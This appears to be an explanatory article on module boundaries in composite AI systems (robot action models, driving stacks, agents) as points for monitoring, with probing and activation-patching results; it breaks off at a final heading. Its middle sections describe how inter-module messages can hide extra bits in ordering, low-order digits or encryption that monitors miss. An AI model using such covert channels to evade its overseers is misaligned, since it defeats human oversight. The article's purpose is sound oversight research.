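# Module boundaries in composite AI systems as points for oversight and inspection

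## What module boundaries are and what makes one worth inspecting

A composite AI system has two or more parts, called modules, that pass signals to one another. Each module has its own job, whether or not engineers trained it separately. A boundary is the place where one module's output becomes another's input. The message that crosses it may be a sentence, a record with named fields, or a block of internal numbers. Robots, self-driving cars, chatbots that accept pictures, and agents that call other software are all composite systems. Boundaries are an obvious place to inspect such a system, because engineers know where they are and can usually record what crosses them. Whether a boundary is a better place to inspect than other points in the same system depends on whether its messages are easier to read, smaller, and more important to what the system does next than the signals at those points.

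### One instruction, from camera to arm

In a scene from *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), a robot arm at a table with an apple on the left and a banana on the right is told to "pick up the apple". The paper traces how information moves between the parts of such robots. The arm's controller is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a model of this kind whose weights and training data are public.

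In MolmoAct2, an image encoder converts each camera picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers). These vectors cross the first boundary into the connector, a layer that pools them into fewer vectors and projects them into the format in which a language model receives words. The connector's output crosses a second boundary into the language model, which also receives the instruction and the robot's current posture. Each posture reading is rounded to one of 256 levels and written as a token, the unit of text that a language model processes.

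The third boundary is much wider. The language model has 36 layers, and each layer computes two vectors for every token: a key, which works like an address, and a value, which holds the content stored at that address. The stored keys and values make up the KV cache. The action expert, the module that produces the movements, also has 36 layers, and each uses the keys and values from the language-model layer at the same depth. The expert starts from random noise and refines it step by step into about one second of motion.

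That motion crosses a last boundary, to the motors. In π0.5, a comparable model from the company Physical Intelligence, the model sends target positions for the arms, gripper and torso and target speeds for the wheeled base 50 times a second. Simple feedback controllers follow these targets with no further trajectory planning or collision detection (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *π0.5*). Nothing downstream will therefore correct the arm if it is heading for the banana.

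π0.5 has a further boundary, and this one carries words. Given a broad request such as "put away the dishes", the model first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then produces movements for that subtask. One network does both jobs. Black and colleagues write the arrangement as a product of two probabilities:

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

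Here ℓ is the user's request, ℓ̂ the written subtask, o the camera images together with the robot's posture, and a the movement. The factor that produces the movement does not include ℓ, so the request can affect the arm only through the subtask. The images appear in both factors, so they can also affect the movement directly, and reading the subtasks may not reveal that influence to someone supervising the robot.

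### The same joints in other systems

Without its action expert, MolmoAct2 would be an ordinary image-language model, with an encoder, a connector, and a language model that outputs text. An image classifier is even simpler. Its encoder condenses a picture into one vector, typically of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and an output head, often a single layer of weights, turns that vector into a score for each class.

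In a self-driving car, the main boundary lies between perception, which works out what surrounds the vehicle, and the planner, which chooses a path. Autoware is an open-source driving system with published interfaces. According to Autoware's *Planning*, its planner receives a list of objects with their class and shape, a grid map of obstacles and blind spots, the state of the traffic lights, and a cloud of obstacle points without shape or velocity. Each object record gives the probability that the object exists, its class, its motion and predicted path, and its dimensions. The class is a number from a fixed list. In *ObjectClassification* from ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, 1 stands for a car, 7 for a pedestrian and 8 for an animal. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* also describes boundaries within perception. Detectors pass objects to a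 tracker, which gives each one an identity and a velocity, and the tracker passes them to a module that predicts their paths.

A retrieval system answers questions in two steps. A retriever searches a collection of documents and picks out a few passages, which are the message it sends to a generator. The generator, usually a language model, then writes the answer with those passages as part of its input.

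A tool-using agent sends requests to its tools and receives replies. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to outside software. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), a weather request names the tool, `get_weather`, and gives one argument, the location "New York". The reply contains a short text (72°F, partly cloudy) and an error flag. A tool can also declare in advance the fields and types in its replies, and the receiving program should then check each reply against that declaration. Since the protocol's July 2026 version, every request also carries the protocol version and the client's details, as Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless Updates* explains, so an inspector can interpret a single request without the connection's earlier history. An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and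 tool calls in one run.

### Kinds of message

Text, structured records, internal vectors and KV caches differ mainly in how easily an outsider can interpret them. A structured record has a format fixed in advance, which can force a network to produce something intelligible. Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Gradient-Based Learning of Black-Box Function Interfaces*, trained a network to add up handwritten digits with the help of an ordinary addition program. During training, a second network imitated the program so that the error in the sum could guide learning. The real program replaced it afterwards. The first network learned to pass on digits because the program took digits as input. It identified 98.6% of test digits correctly, although its training data gave only the sums.

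Internal vectors and KV caches are under no such pressure. Their meaning arises in training and need not resemble anything a person would write. Developers still use them because writing text out and reading it back in takes time and loses detail. When two agents run on copies of the same language model, one can pass the other its KV cache directly, which *KVMARK* (2026) describes as preserving the sender's full internal state. Caches from different models generally need some alignment, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026). Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, aligned them by plain interpolation without extra training, and the receiving model began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, used a small trained adapter for agents with differing contexts and measured an 8.5-fold speed-up over text. Gains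 of this size give developers a reason to send arrays of numbers instead of messages a supervisor could read.

Some systems send both learned vectors and readable records between modules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model whose modules communicate through learned vectors, supplemented by compact records of objects and road elements. The diagram that Tsui (2026) presented in *ML at Waymo* labels the sensor module's output "Objects, sensor embeddings", where embeddings are learned vectors. The object list is a genuine message, but someone who reads it sees only part of what the sensor module sends.

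### Designed and functional boundaries

Every boundary described so far is a designed boundary, meaning one that appears in the engineers' diagram of the system. A functional boundary is where experiments show that one part takes its information from another. The two can differ. MolmoAct2's diagram has 36 connections between the language model and the action expert, but *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports that the influence on the arm was concentrated in a narrow band of neighbouring layers. An inspector who relied on the diagram would spend effort on many connections that have little influence. A functional boundary could also lie inside a single network, where the diagram shows no boundary.

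### Readable, compressible, causally used

A message is readable if a person or a simple tool can state its content correctly. It is compressible if engineers can make it much smaller with little change in what the system does. Information in it is causally used if altering that information changes the receiving module's behaviour. The robot shows that a well-made boundary can have some of these properties without the others.

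Suppose the robot writes "pick up the apple" before it moves, and an engineer changes "apple" to "banana" before the sentence reaches the action expert. If the arm still goes to the apple, the sentence was readable but did not affect the target. The expert must have taken its target from somewhere else, perhaps from the keys and values computed for the user's original words. A supervisor who relied on the sentence would have been reading text that described the action without controlling it.

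The keys and values are the opposite case. Replacing them can send the arm to the other fruit, so the arm's movement depends on them, but nobody can tell which fruit they indicate by looking at the numbers. A simple tool might be able to identify the fruit, but researchers would have to demonstrate that for each model.

A small message isn't necessarily readable, and the module that receives it may not use it. The MolmoAct2-Think variant predicts how far away the surfaces in the scene are before it acts. Fang and colleagues encode this depth map as a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell holds one of 128 learned codes. The whole grid takes at most 700 bits, about as much as ninety letters of plain text, but a person can't interpret the codes until a decoder turns them back into distances. A message that the receiver ignores could be deleted without changing anything, so small size is weak evidence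 that a boundary is worth inspecting until someone has shown that the message affects what the receiver does.

How far a message can be compressed also depends on which behaviour must be preserved. A robot arm needs only one bit to choose between two fruits, but far more information to close its gripper around a particular apple. A person can read the arm's camera image at a glance, but compressing the image until it preserved only the choice of fruit would ruin the grasp. Reading a message may also not reveal everything in it, because it can carry information beyond what its labels describe, which researchers call leakage.

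### Ways of testing a boundary

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. For the robot, a probe might take the language model's vectors at one layer and predict whether the apple is on the left or the right. If it succeeds on new scenes, the vectors contain that information in a form a simple tool can extract, though the action expert may not use it.

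Activation patching tests use directly. Researchers replace an internal signal in one run with the same signal from another run and see what changes: they might copy the keys and values from a run with the apple on the right into a run with the apple on the left, and watch where the arm goes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* scores the result as

$$E = \frac{\langle \tau_{\text{patch}} - \tau_{o},\; \tau_{\text{ref}} - \tau_{o} \rangle}{\lVert \tau_{\text{ref}} - \tau_{o} \rVert^{2}}$$

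where τ_o is the hand's path without the patch, τ_patch its path with the patch, and τ_ref its path in the original scene when the instruction asks for the other fruit. A patch that shifts the path all the way towards the other fruit scores 1, and a patch with no effect in that direction scores 0. The score misses sideways movement, so the experimenters also measured the plain distance between the paths.

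In an ablation, researchers remove or block a signal to see what is lost. MolmoBot, a relative of MolmoAct2, normally has 36 connections between its language model and its action expert. A version trained with only three of them succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the full model, so the other 33 weren't needed for those tasks.

A bypass is a path by which information reaches the receiver without passing through the inspected message. π0.5 has one, since the camera images reach the action stage alongside the written subtask. Autoware has one too, because a construction cone missing from the object list can still reach the planner as a cluster of obstacle points. Where a bypass exists, finding no problem in the message does not guarantee that the receiver will behave well.

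A monitor is a separate process that checks a running system's signals and can raise an alarm or stop the system. Autoware has a validator that checks each planned trajectory before it reaches the vehicle's controller, and Waymo runs a separate validation layer on board that also checks the planner's output before the car moves. On the robot, a monitor could compare the target location with the instruction and halt the arm if it was heading for the banana.

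### The need for a comparison point

Suppose a probe at the boundary between the language model and the action expert correctly distinguishes left from right in 95% of new scenes. That accuracy alone isn't enough reason to put a monitor there, because the camera image also contains the apple's position, and simple geometry is enough to work out from the planned movement where the hand is going. If the same probe also scores 95% ten layers earlier, the boundary is only one of many good places for a monitor.

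Showing that a boundary is special requires taking the same measurement at other points in the same system, such as the raw inputs, layers deep inside a module, and the final output. Probes need the same training scenes and the same capacity, and monitors need the same false alarm rate. Patches should replace similar amounts of signal, because replacing all of the signal at one point will usually move the robot's arm more than replacing a small part of it at another. Results may also differ by property. The command to the motors is causally used almost by definition, but once it exists, little time is left to intervene.

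The MolmoBot experiments include one such control. Patching had suggested that the connection at layer 24 was the most influential, so the experimenters adapted one version of the robot to use only that connection and another to use only the connection at layer 12, training each for 50,000 more steps. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports that the layer-24 version succeeded in 54.7% of trials on a picking task and the layer-12 version in 25.7%. Without the layer-12 result, the layer-24 result would show only that the robot can often succeed with a single connection. Both connections belong to the same designed boundary, so the comparison helps locate the functional boundary within it but does not show whether a monitor at layer 24 would work better than one inside the language model or at the motors.

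## Theoretical arguments about what crosses a boundary

### The case for decoding message formats

One reason to expect boundaries to be good places for inspection is that parts which work together must be able to understand each other's messages. Thane Ruthenis develops this idea in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, an essay about modules that form inside a single trained network. (Interpretability is the study of how such networks work internally.)

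Ruthenis imagines a Customer ordering a sculpture from an Artist. The Customer's message must identify one sculpture among all those the Artist could make. If there are only a few, the two can number them and the Customer can send "7". If there are too many for numbering to be practical, the message describes the sculpture piece by piece: the number of people, each person's height, and the expression on each face. Either way, a number or a phrase such as "expression on person 1" must mean the same thing in every order, or the Artist will make the wrong sculpture. Ruthenis expects cooperating modules in a neural network to settle on a consistent format for the same reason.

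A consistent message format would help an inspector in two ways. First, once the inspector had learned the format, every message would be easier to read. Ruthenis compares the task to understanding a set of unknown programs. If random changes to machine code produced each program, working out one gives little help with the next. If the programs share an unfamiliar programming language, learning it is hard, but every program is easier to read afterwards. Second, messages should be easier to edit than a network's weights. Changing weights often has unexpected side effects, because a feature may do several jobs at once. Changing a message in a channel that only carries messages between two modules should have fewer side effects, so an engineer could predict the result.

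In a composite system with designed boundaries, engineers already know that the modules exist, but other uncertainties remain. Decoding a format is useful only if its messages are built from reusable pieces. The numbered list of sculptures is a consistent format, but learning that 7 means a horse doesn't help anyone decode 8. There may also be many formats to decode. Ruthenis expects some modules to each read a network's internal model of the world in their own way. A commenter on the essay was more hopeful, arguing that it would be easier for a module joining two that already communicate to learn their protocol than to teach them a new one.

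### Doubts about clean boundaries

Another commenter, who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, the storage engine of the MySQL database, doubted that working software needs clear boundaries. The commenter cited a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs during almost every query that reads data. It probably works correctly, but twenty years of optimisation have left it tangled, because reusing an existing variable is usually the easiest option. The commenter suspected that neural networks develop similarly, and that training will create a direct connection to a useful neuron unless the architecture rules it out. In a composite system, such a connection would bypass the boundary between modules.

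A reply to this comment pointed out that one long function is a small part of a database, and that the programmers' code comments divide it into five phases. The function's conditions combine perhaps four to eight terms out of hundreds of variables, which is still quite selective. The reply conceded that nobody has a good definition of a program's natural parts, so examples alone are unlikely to settle the dispute. Even if the five phases are real modules, they are of little use to an inspector, because phases inside one function can share any of its variables and there may be no small message between them to watch.

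A separate comment questioned whether people could understand the signals that cross a module boundary. Researchers who look for modules often look for sparse interfaces, where only a few signals connect two busy groups of components. Having few signals simplifies the diagram and suggests that the information crossing the interface can be compressed, but people will understand the signals only if they correspond to human concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that different learners arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. The commenter thought that some version of it might imply that sparse interfaces carry human concepts, but said that someone still had to formalise this claim.

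### Understandable parts and opaque wholes

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a person may understand every part of a system and every connection between the parts and still not understand the system. Wentworth understands how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a neural network. This knowledge covers every piece of the network and how the pieces fit together, but what happens inside the trained network remains a mystery. Similarly, an overseer could check that each logic gate in a computer behaves correctly, and the program running on those gates could still be malicious. In Wentworth's view, the problem gets worse as the pieces get smaller and more numerous.

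One reply was that people regularly build and understand enormous systems made of understandable pieces, such as semiconductor factories with billions of components and the Linux kernel with tens of millions of lines of code. Wentworth's argument shows only that understandable parts aren't enough to make a system understandable; engineers can still choose to combine them in an understandable way. The person who replied also thought that equally powerful systems that nobody understands might be much easier to build. Another participant doubted that people understand such large systems well enough to give solid guarantees about them.

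In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) ask that explanations of a model's parts combine into an explanation of the whole, match the computation the model performs, and be short enough for a person to use. A transistor-level explanation of a neural network meets the first two requirements but is far too long. Gauderis and colleagues also warn that a network's layers may not be its meaningful units of computation, since researchers have found mechanisms that span several layers.

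A composite system usually has only a few modules, so an explanation at that level could be short, though it is less clear that it would be accurate. The messages between modules show what each one passed on, but not how it would respond to an unfamiliar input. Wentworth's argument therefore applies most strongly to the inference that a robot is safe because each of its messages looked reasonable.

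### Modules in ordinary software

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a program into modules. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design has one module for each processing step: input, rotation, sorting and output. The modules communicate through shared tables in memory, so they all depend on how the tables store the text. In the alternative design, each module hides one design decision from the others. For instance, a storage module supplies any character on request without revealing how it stores the lines. Changing the storage format means rewriting every module in the conventional design but only one in the alternative.

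The same difference affects how easily a person can understand the program. To follow the output module in the conventional design, a reader must know something about input, rotation and sorting, because parts of the tables make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. Parnas concluded that it is almost always a mistake to divide a program into modules by starting from a flowchart of its processing steps. Many AI systems are divided this way, with perception before planning or retrieval before generation. A block of learned vectors passed between two such steps resembles Parnas's shared tables, since its meaning depends on how both modules work. An object list is closer to a good interface, because a planner can use it without knowing which sensor or network found each object.

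However, information hiding also makes oversight harder. Parnas wanted an interface to reveal as little as possible about a module's inner workings. If a perception module's object list follows this advice, an inspector can see that the module found a pedestrian but not that it relied on a shadow. Parnas also noted that the boundaries might not be visible in the finished program, because an efficient implementation could merge code from different modules. So even in ordinary software, a designed boundary may exist only in the version that engineers read.

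In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explained when a small amount of information about each part of a system is enough to follow the whole. He described a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room reach nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the whole building is nearly uniform. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures will change across the building. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable because their parts behave almost independently over short periods, and over longer periods each part is affected only by the overall state of the others.

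Simon also gave a reason to expect such systems to be common. He described two watchmakers who each build watches from 1,000 parts, and whose unfinished work falls apart whenever the phone rings. One first builds stable units of ten parts, so each interruption destroys little work. If each part added carries a one in a hundred chance of interruption, Simon estimated that the other watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. By analogy, complex things appear much sooner if they evolve from stable smaller units.

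This argument transfers poorly to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, and a half-trained network does not fall apart when training stops, so stable sub-units offer no comparable advantage. Researchers therefore need to measure whether two modules are only weakly connected. The MolmoBot version with three connections instead of 36 succeeded, which suggests that the parts of a system can depend on each other less than their number of connections would indicate. Simon added that we may be largely unable to observe or understand complex systems without this structure. That weakens the reply to Wentworth based on factories and the Linux kernel, since people may have built and maintained those systems successfully because they divide so well into parts.

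### Components without specifications

In traditional software, a specification states what counts as a correct output for each input. When a system fails, engineers can check each component against its specification to find the one at fault. Kästner, Kang and Apel, in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, point out that learned components have no such specifications. Engineers instead accept a model that is right, say, 95% of the time.

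The accuracy of each module does not determine the accuracy of the system. Suppose three modules are each right 95% of the time, and the final answer is right only when all three are. The system is then right about 86% of the time if the modules fail independently, 95% if they always fail together, and 85% if no two ever fail together. In practice, a later module may also correct an earlier one's mistake or turn a harmless mistake into a serious one.

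Kästner and colleagues describe a captioning system in which an object detector sends its findings to a language model, which writes 500 candidate sentences. A third model ranks the sentences by how well they fit the picture. Given a photograph of a cake-shaped stack of nappies at a baby shower, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector reported a blender with low confidence, the language model wrote an implausible sentence about it, and the ranker chose that sentence despite the low confidence. An inspector could read every message and still not know which module to repair. The same difficulty arises with recorded agent traces.

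Modules can also affect one another outside their official channels. In a house with automatic heating, a ceiling fan and motorised windows, each controller may work as intended while the fan pushes heated air out through an open window. Inspecting the messages between the controllers would not reveal the problem. Kästner and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system as well as its parts.

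They also recommend isolating components and letting them communicate only through controlled channels, where the system can intercept, change or block a message. In a self-driving car, for example, cruise control, emergency braking and the map may each output a different speed, and a simple rule can choose the lowest without anyone knowing which was correct. The argument for intervening at boundaries therefore holds even if messages are no easier to read there than elsewhere.

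### The limit on what a message can carry

Information theory makes the problem of hidden channels precise. Let X be a system's input, M the message at a boundary, and Y the output of the receiving module. The entropy H(X) measures uncertainty about the input in bits. The mutual information between X and M is the average amount by which knowing M reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(X;M) = H(X) - H(X \mid M)$$

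If X can affect Y only through M, the data-processing inequality holds:

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;M)$$

In other words, the receiver's output cannot reflect more about the input than the message contained. The proof takes two lines. The information that M and Y together hold about X can be split up in two ways:

$$I(X;M) + I(X;Y \mid M) = I(X;Y) + I(X;M \mid Y)$$

Once M is known, Y provides no further information about X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;M) is at least as large as I(X;Y).

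A bypass B changes the limit to

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;M,B) = I(X;M) + I(X;B \mid M)$$

The extra term is whatever the bypass reveals about the input beyond the message. For the camera images that bypass π0.5's written subtask, this term is vast, so even a five-word subtask puts no useful limit on how much of the scene can influence the arm. A boundary is a complete checkpoint, a place where everything the receiver learns about the input must pass, only when no bypass exists. (A bypass that merely repeats the message would do no harm.)

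Some bypasses are easy to overlook. In the captioning system, the ranker receives the original photograph as well as the candidate sentences. A planner that stores earlier object lists can act on an object missing from the current one, so an inspector would need the earlier lists too. The heated air in the automated house is also a bypass, but wiring diagrams don't show it because it runs through the physical world.

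A complete checkpoint covers what the receiver can learn about the input, but not what the receiver does with it. A faulty planner can still steer into a wall after receiving a perfect object list. Complete checkpoints also exist outside module boundaries. In a simple network where each layer feeds only the next, the full output of any layer is a complete checkpoint.

If a message M is computed entirely from a layer L inside the sending module, the data processing inequality gives I(X;M) ≤ I(X;L), so the message contains no more information about the input X than the layer does. A boundary can therefore be a better place to inspect than an earlier layer only for some other reason, such as smaller or more readable messages.

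### A camera frame and an object list

A colour frame 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 pixels high, with 24 bits per pixel, takes up 49,766,400 bits. Suppose a perception module reduces it to a list of at most 20 objects, each described by eight 16-bit numbers: class, two position coordinates, heading, speed, length, width, and the probability that the object exists. A full list takes 20 × 8 × 16 = 2,560 bits, so the frame is 19,440 times larger. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the frame contains less information than its raw size suggests, but still far more than the list can hold.

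A list in this format cannot include ice on the road, a police officer's hand signals, or the twenty-first pedestrian in a crowd. No planner that receives only this list can respond to the ice, and a monitor that reads only the list cannot detect it either. The monitor could detect that a car has jumped ten metres between frames, but it would need the image or another sensor to detect a pedestrian that perception missed.

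The list can also carry more information than its labels describe. Twenty different objects can appear in any of 20! orders, so their order can encode about 61 extra bits. If each position coordinate covers 200 metres, 16 bits divide it into steps of about 3 millimetres. Changing the last five bits of a coordinate moves the object by less than 10 centimetres along that axis, so 20 objects with two coordinates each can carry another 200 bits. If engineers trained perception and planning together, the planner could come to rely on these details, and a person reading the list would probably not notice. In an early warning about this kind of problem, Parnas called it a design error to specify the order of the rotation module's results when other modules didn't need a particular order.

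Suppose an engineer encrypts the list and gives the planner the key. Encryption is reversible, so the encrypted list carries the same information about the scene. It is the same size, and the planner drives the same way after decrypting it, but to anyone without the key it looks like random noise. A message can therefore be compact, causally used and a complete checkpoint without being readable.

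### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that captures this difference. Ordinary mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could break the encryption. Their measure instead specifies a family 𝒱 of predictors that the observer is allowed to use. For a message M and a property Z that the observer wants to know, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, the usable information is

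$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(M \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid M)$$

Here H_𝒱(Z | M) is the average error of the best predictor in the family 𝒱 given the message, and H_𝒱(Z | ∅) is the average error of the best predictor given no input. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the true answer. The measure equals mutual information if 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, and it shows how much a simple probe can read from the message if 𝒱 contains only simple probes.

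Usable information can increase as a signal moves through a system, although ordinary information cannot, by the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which turns a text that is almost useless to a language-processing program into a useful one. Similarly, the pixels of a frame already determine roughly where a pedestrian is standing, but a simple probe would struggle to find the position there, while the object list gives it as a labelled number. This is a sound reason to expect a boundary to be more readable than the raw input, but not to expect it to be more readable than the last few layers of the perception module, because most of the processing has already taken place by then.

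Scrambling also hinders some observers more than others. If an engineer shuffles the list's 160 numbers into a fixed but arbitrary order, a person can no longer follow it, but a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which position holds which quantity. A planner trained on shuffled lists would also do well, because a network whose first layer is connected to every input can learn equally well from any fixed order. Training alone therefore does little to favour arrangements that people find natural. Strong encryption would also stop a probe that lacks the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related case, a strong pseudorandom generator, which is a program that expands a short secret key into a long string of digits. The digits look random to any observer who lacks the key and has a realistic amount of computing time.

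Learned messages are unlikely to be as obscure as encrypted ones, because the receiving module has to extract what it needs with limited computation. So for any information the receiver uses, there must be a decoder no larger than the receiver. This gives some reason to expect probes at boundaries to work, but the same reasoning applies within a module, where each layer has to use the output of the one before.

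### Whether training makes messages compact

A designed boundary can carry far more than the receiver needs, so its messages will be compact only if something removes the excess. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, described what an ideal compact message would look like. They sought a short code for a signal X that keeps as much information as possible about another signal Y, such as the names that go with pictures of faces. If T is the code, the best one minimises

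$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The first term is the amount of information T retains about the input, and the second is the amount it retains about what matters. Increasing β shifts the balance from a very short code towards one that keeps every relevant detail. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) connects this to the data-processing inequality, under which a code computed from X cannot hold more information about Y than X did, so at best it keeps everything relevant.

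Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby later suggested that neural networks approach such codes on their own, first learning to predict the output and then compressing the input by discarding irrelevant details. The evidence is mixed. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) recounts that networks using ReLU, a common type of unit, performed well on new data without a compression phase. But *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) found both phases in a language model with 7 billion parameters, which came close to the theoretical optimum by the end of training. Smaller models had more trouble compressing.

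*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that real representations can fall short of the ideal by losing relevant information or keeping irrelevant information. It also gives an architectural reason why language models may keep irrelevant information. Their residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, tend to carry forward details that the network might otherwise discard.

None of these findings is specific to boundaries. If training compresses representations, it may do so throughout a network, so the message at a boundary may be no more compact than the layers on either side. Engineers who want a small message at a particular point may have to limit the channel themselves. Concept bottleneck models, for example, have a network predict named concepts before it gives its answer.

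## Experiments that swap signals inside robot and image-language models

Much of what a planner or an action expert receives may not affect its output, so researchers have to change the signals to find out which ones matter. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, published in October 2026, reports such experiments at the boundary between a robot's language model and its action expert. The experimenters made more than 775,000 patches in π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot to learn which connections steer the arm and what information they supply.

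### Which connections steer the arm

In all three robots, the camera images and the instruction reach the action expert only after the language model has processed them. All the information the expert receives about the scene and the request therefore crosses the boundary between the two modules, where it can be inspected, although MolmoBot's expert also receives the robot's posture directly. The boundary is wide, with 36 connections in MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 and 18 in π0.5.

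The experimenters placed 13 pairs of household objects on a table, each pair in both left-right arrangements, and combined each of the 26 scenes with a request for either object. They ran a model on one input and replaced the signal that a single connection supplied to the expert with the signal it had supplied for a different input. They left the other connections and the language model's own computation unchanged. Both runs started from the same random noise, so any change in the planned movement came from the replacement.

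As before, the score E is 1 if a patch shifts the hand's path all the way to the path for the other object, and 0 if it has no effect in that direction. In terms of lengths and angles,

$$E = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{patch}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{ref}} \rVert}\,\cos\theta$$

where Δ_patch is the shift that the patch causes, Δ_ref is the full shift, and θ is the angle between them. A patch that moves the path half the distance, straight towards the other object, scores 0.5. A patch that moves it the full distance but 60 degrees off course also scores 0.5. When the experimenters measured plain distance instead, the same connections stood out.

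In MolmoBot, patching the connection at layer 24 alone moved the path more than halfway to the other object, and patching it with its two neighbours moved the path close to 70% of the way. In π0.5, the strongest single connection scored over 0.35 and the strongest three in a row scored over 0.7. MolmoAct2's scores were lower, nearly 0.3 and just over 0.4. Most other single connections had little effect in any of the robots.

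The experimenters also tried the reverse, patching every connection except the strongest one or three. Leaving the strongest band intact substantially reduced the shift in the arm's course, but an appreciable shift remained. The weaker connections therefore have some influence on the arm when they act together, and a monitor that read only the strongest band would miss the signals they carry.

### What the message contains

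Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the requested object is the apple. Without a patch, the arm reaches left. The experimenters took replacement signals from runs that differed in the scene, the request or both. The last three columns of the table show where the arm should go if the replaced signal contains only the scene's layout, only the requested object's identity, or only the target's location.

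| Comparison | Scene in the other run | Request in the other run | Layout | Object | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | banana left, apple right | banana | right | right | left |
| B | apple left, banana right | banana | left | right | right |
| C | banana left, apple right | apple | right | left | right |

In comparison A, the other run also reaches left, because its target, the banana, is there. If the patch transfers that run's layout, the arm reaches right for the apple, because the apple was there in the other scene. If the patch transfers the target object, the arm reaches right for the banana, because the banana is there in its own scene. The arm still reaches left only if the patch transfers the location.

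The same predictions follow from the formula G = V(S), where G is the target's location, V is the layout that maps each object to its position, and S is the requested object. If V′ and S′ are the values from the other run, replacing the layout gives V′(S), replacing the object gives V(S′), and replacing the location gives V′(S′).

The results at the boundary matched the location column. Patches in comparisons B and C redirected the arm, mostly through the narrow band of connections. In comparison A, E stayed within 0.022 of zero at every connection and every group of three in all three robots. The two runs in comparison A have different pictures and words but the same destination, so a message containing only the destination would be the same in both.

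This null result could also occur if the connection carried the layout and the object's identity separately. A connection carries vectors for every token, so patching it would replace both together, and the expert would combine them into V′(S′), which is again the position on the left. To rule this out, the experimenters patched only some of the tokens inside the language model at the same layers: the image tokens, the noun, or all the text. If the expert took the layout from the image tokens and the object from the noun, replacing either alone in comparison A would have sent the arm right. No such patch moved E more than 0.05 from zero, while patches at those layers scored between 0.42 and 0.88 in comparisons B and C.

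The text positions could still hold a layout and an object separately, since replacing all the text would replace both. The simpler explanation is that they hold the target's location. The form this takes is unknown. It could be a coordinate or the start of a movement plan for that spot.

### Other points with large effects

Patches outside the boundary can also have a large effect on the arm. In the language model's early layers, patching the image tokens of the more influential camera brought E close to 1 in comparisons A and C, higher than patching any single connection at the boundary did. This comparison is unfair to the boundary, though, because a patch in an early layer changes everything computed from it, including what all the connections later supply, while a patch at one connection leaves the others unchanged.

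Early image tokens encode where both fruits are, but not which one the user wants. The early noun token encodes only which fruit is wanted, so copying "banana" from a scene with the banana on the left sends the arm to the banana on the right in its own scene. By the time signals reach the action expert, the language model has combined the fruit's identity and position into a destination. An overseer could compare that destination with the request before the arm moves, but could not do this with the early image tokens or the early noun token alone.

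But the destination is also available inside the language model, shortly before the expert uses it. In MolmoAct2, it first appears in text positions that seem unrelated to fruit. At layer 18, patching four tokens retained 89% of the effect of patching all 79 text tokens tested: the noun, the full stop after the instruction, and two occurrences of the word "the" in the text that follows. The smallest sufficient set grew to ten or eleven tokens at layers 19 to 21, then shrank to five at layer 22, including the final token from which the model begins its action output. So the information at the boundary is more finished than in the early layers, but the layers just before the boundary contain much the same information, possibly in fewer vectors.

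Experimenters can also test what causes a robot's movements by altering the camera image instead of an internal signal. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blurred random patches of the image and recorded how much the predicted movement changed. The share of influential patches that lay in irrelevant regions, such as walls and reflections, predicted how well a robot coped with new conditions. A supervisor could use this measure as a warning without knowing where the robot's module boundaries are.

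### Retraining with fewer connections

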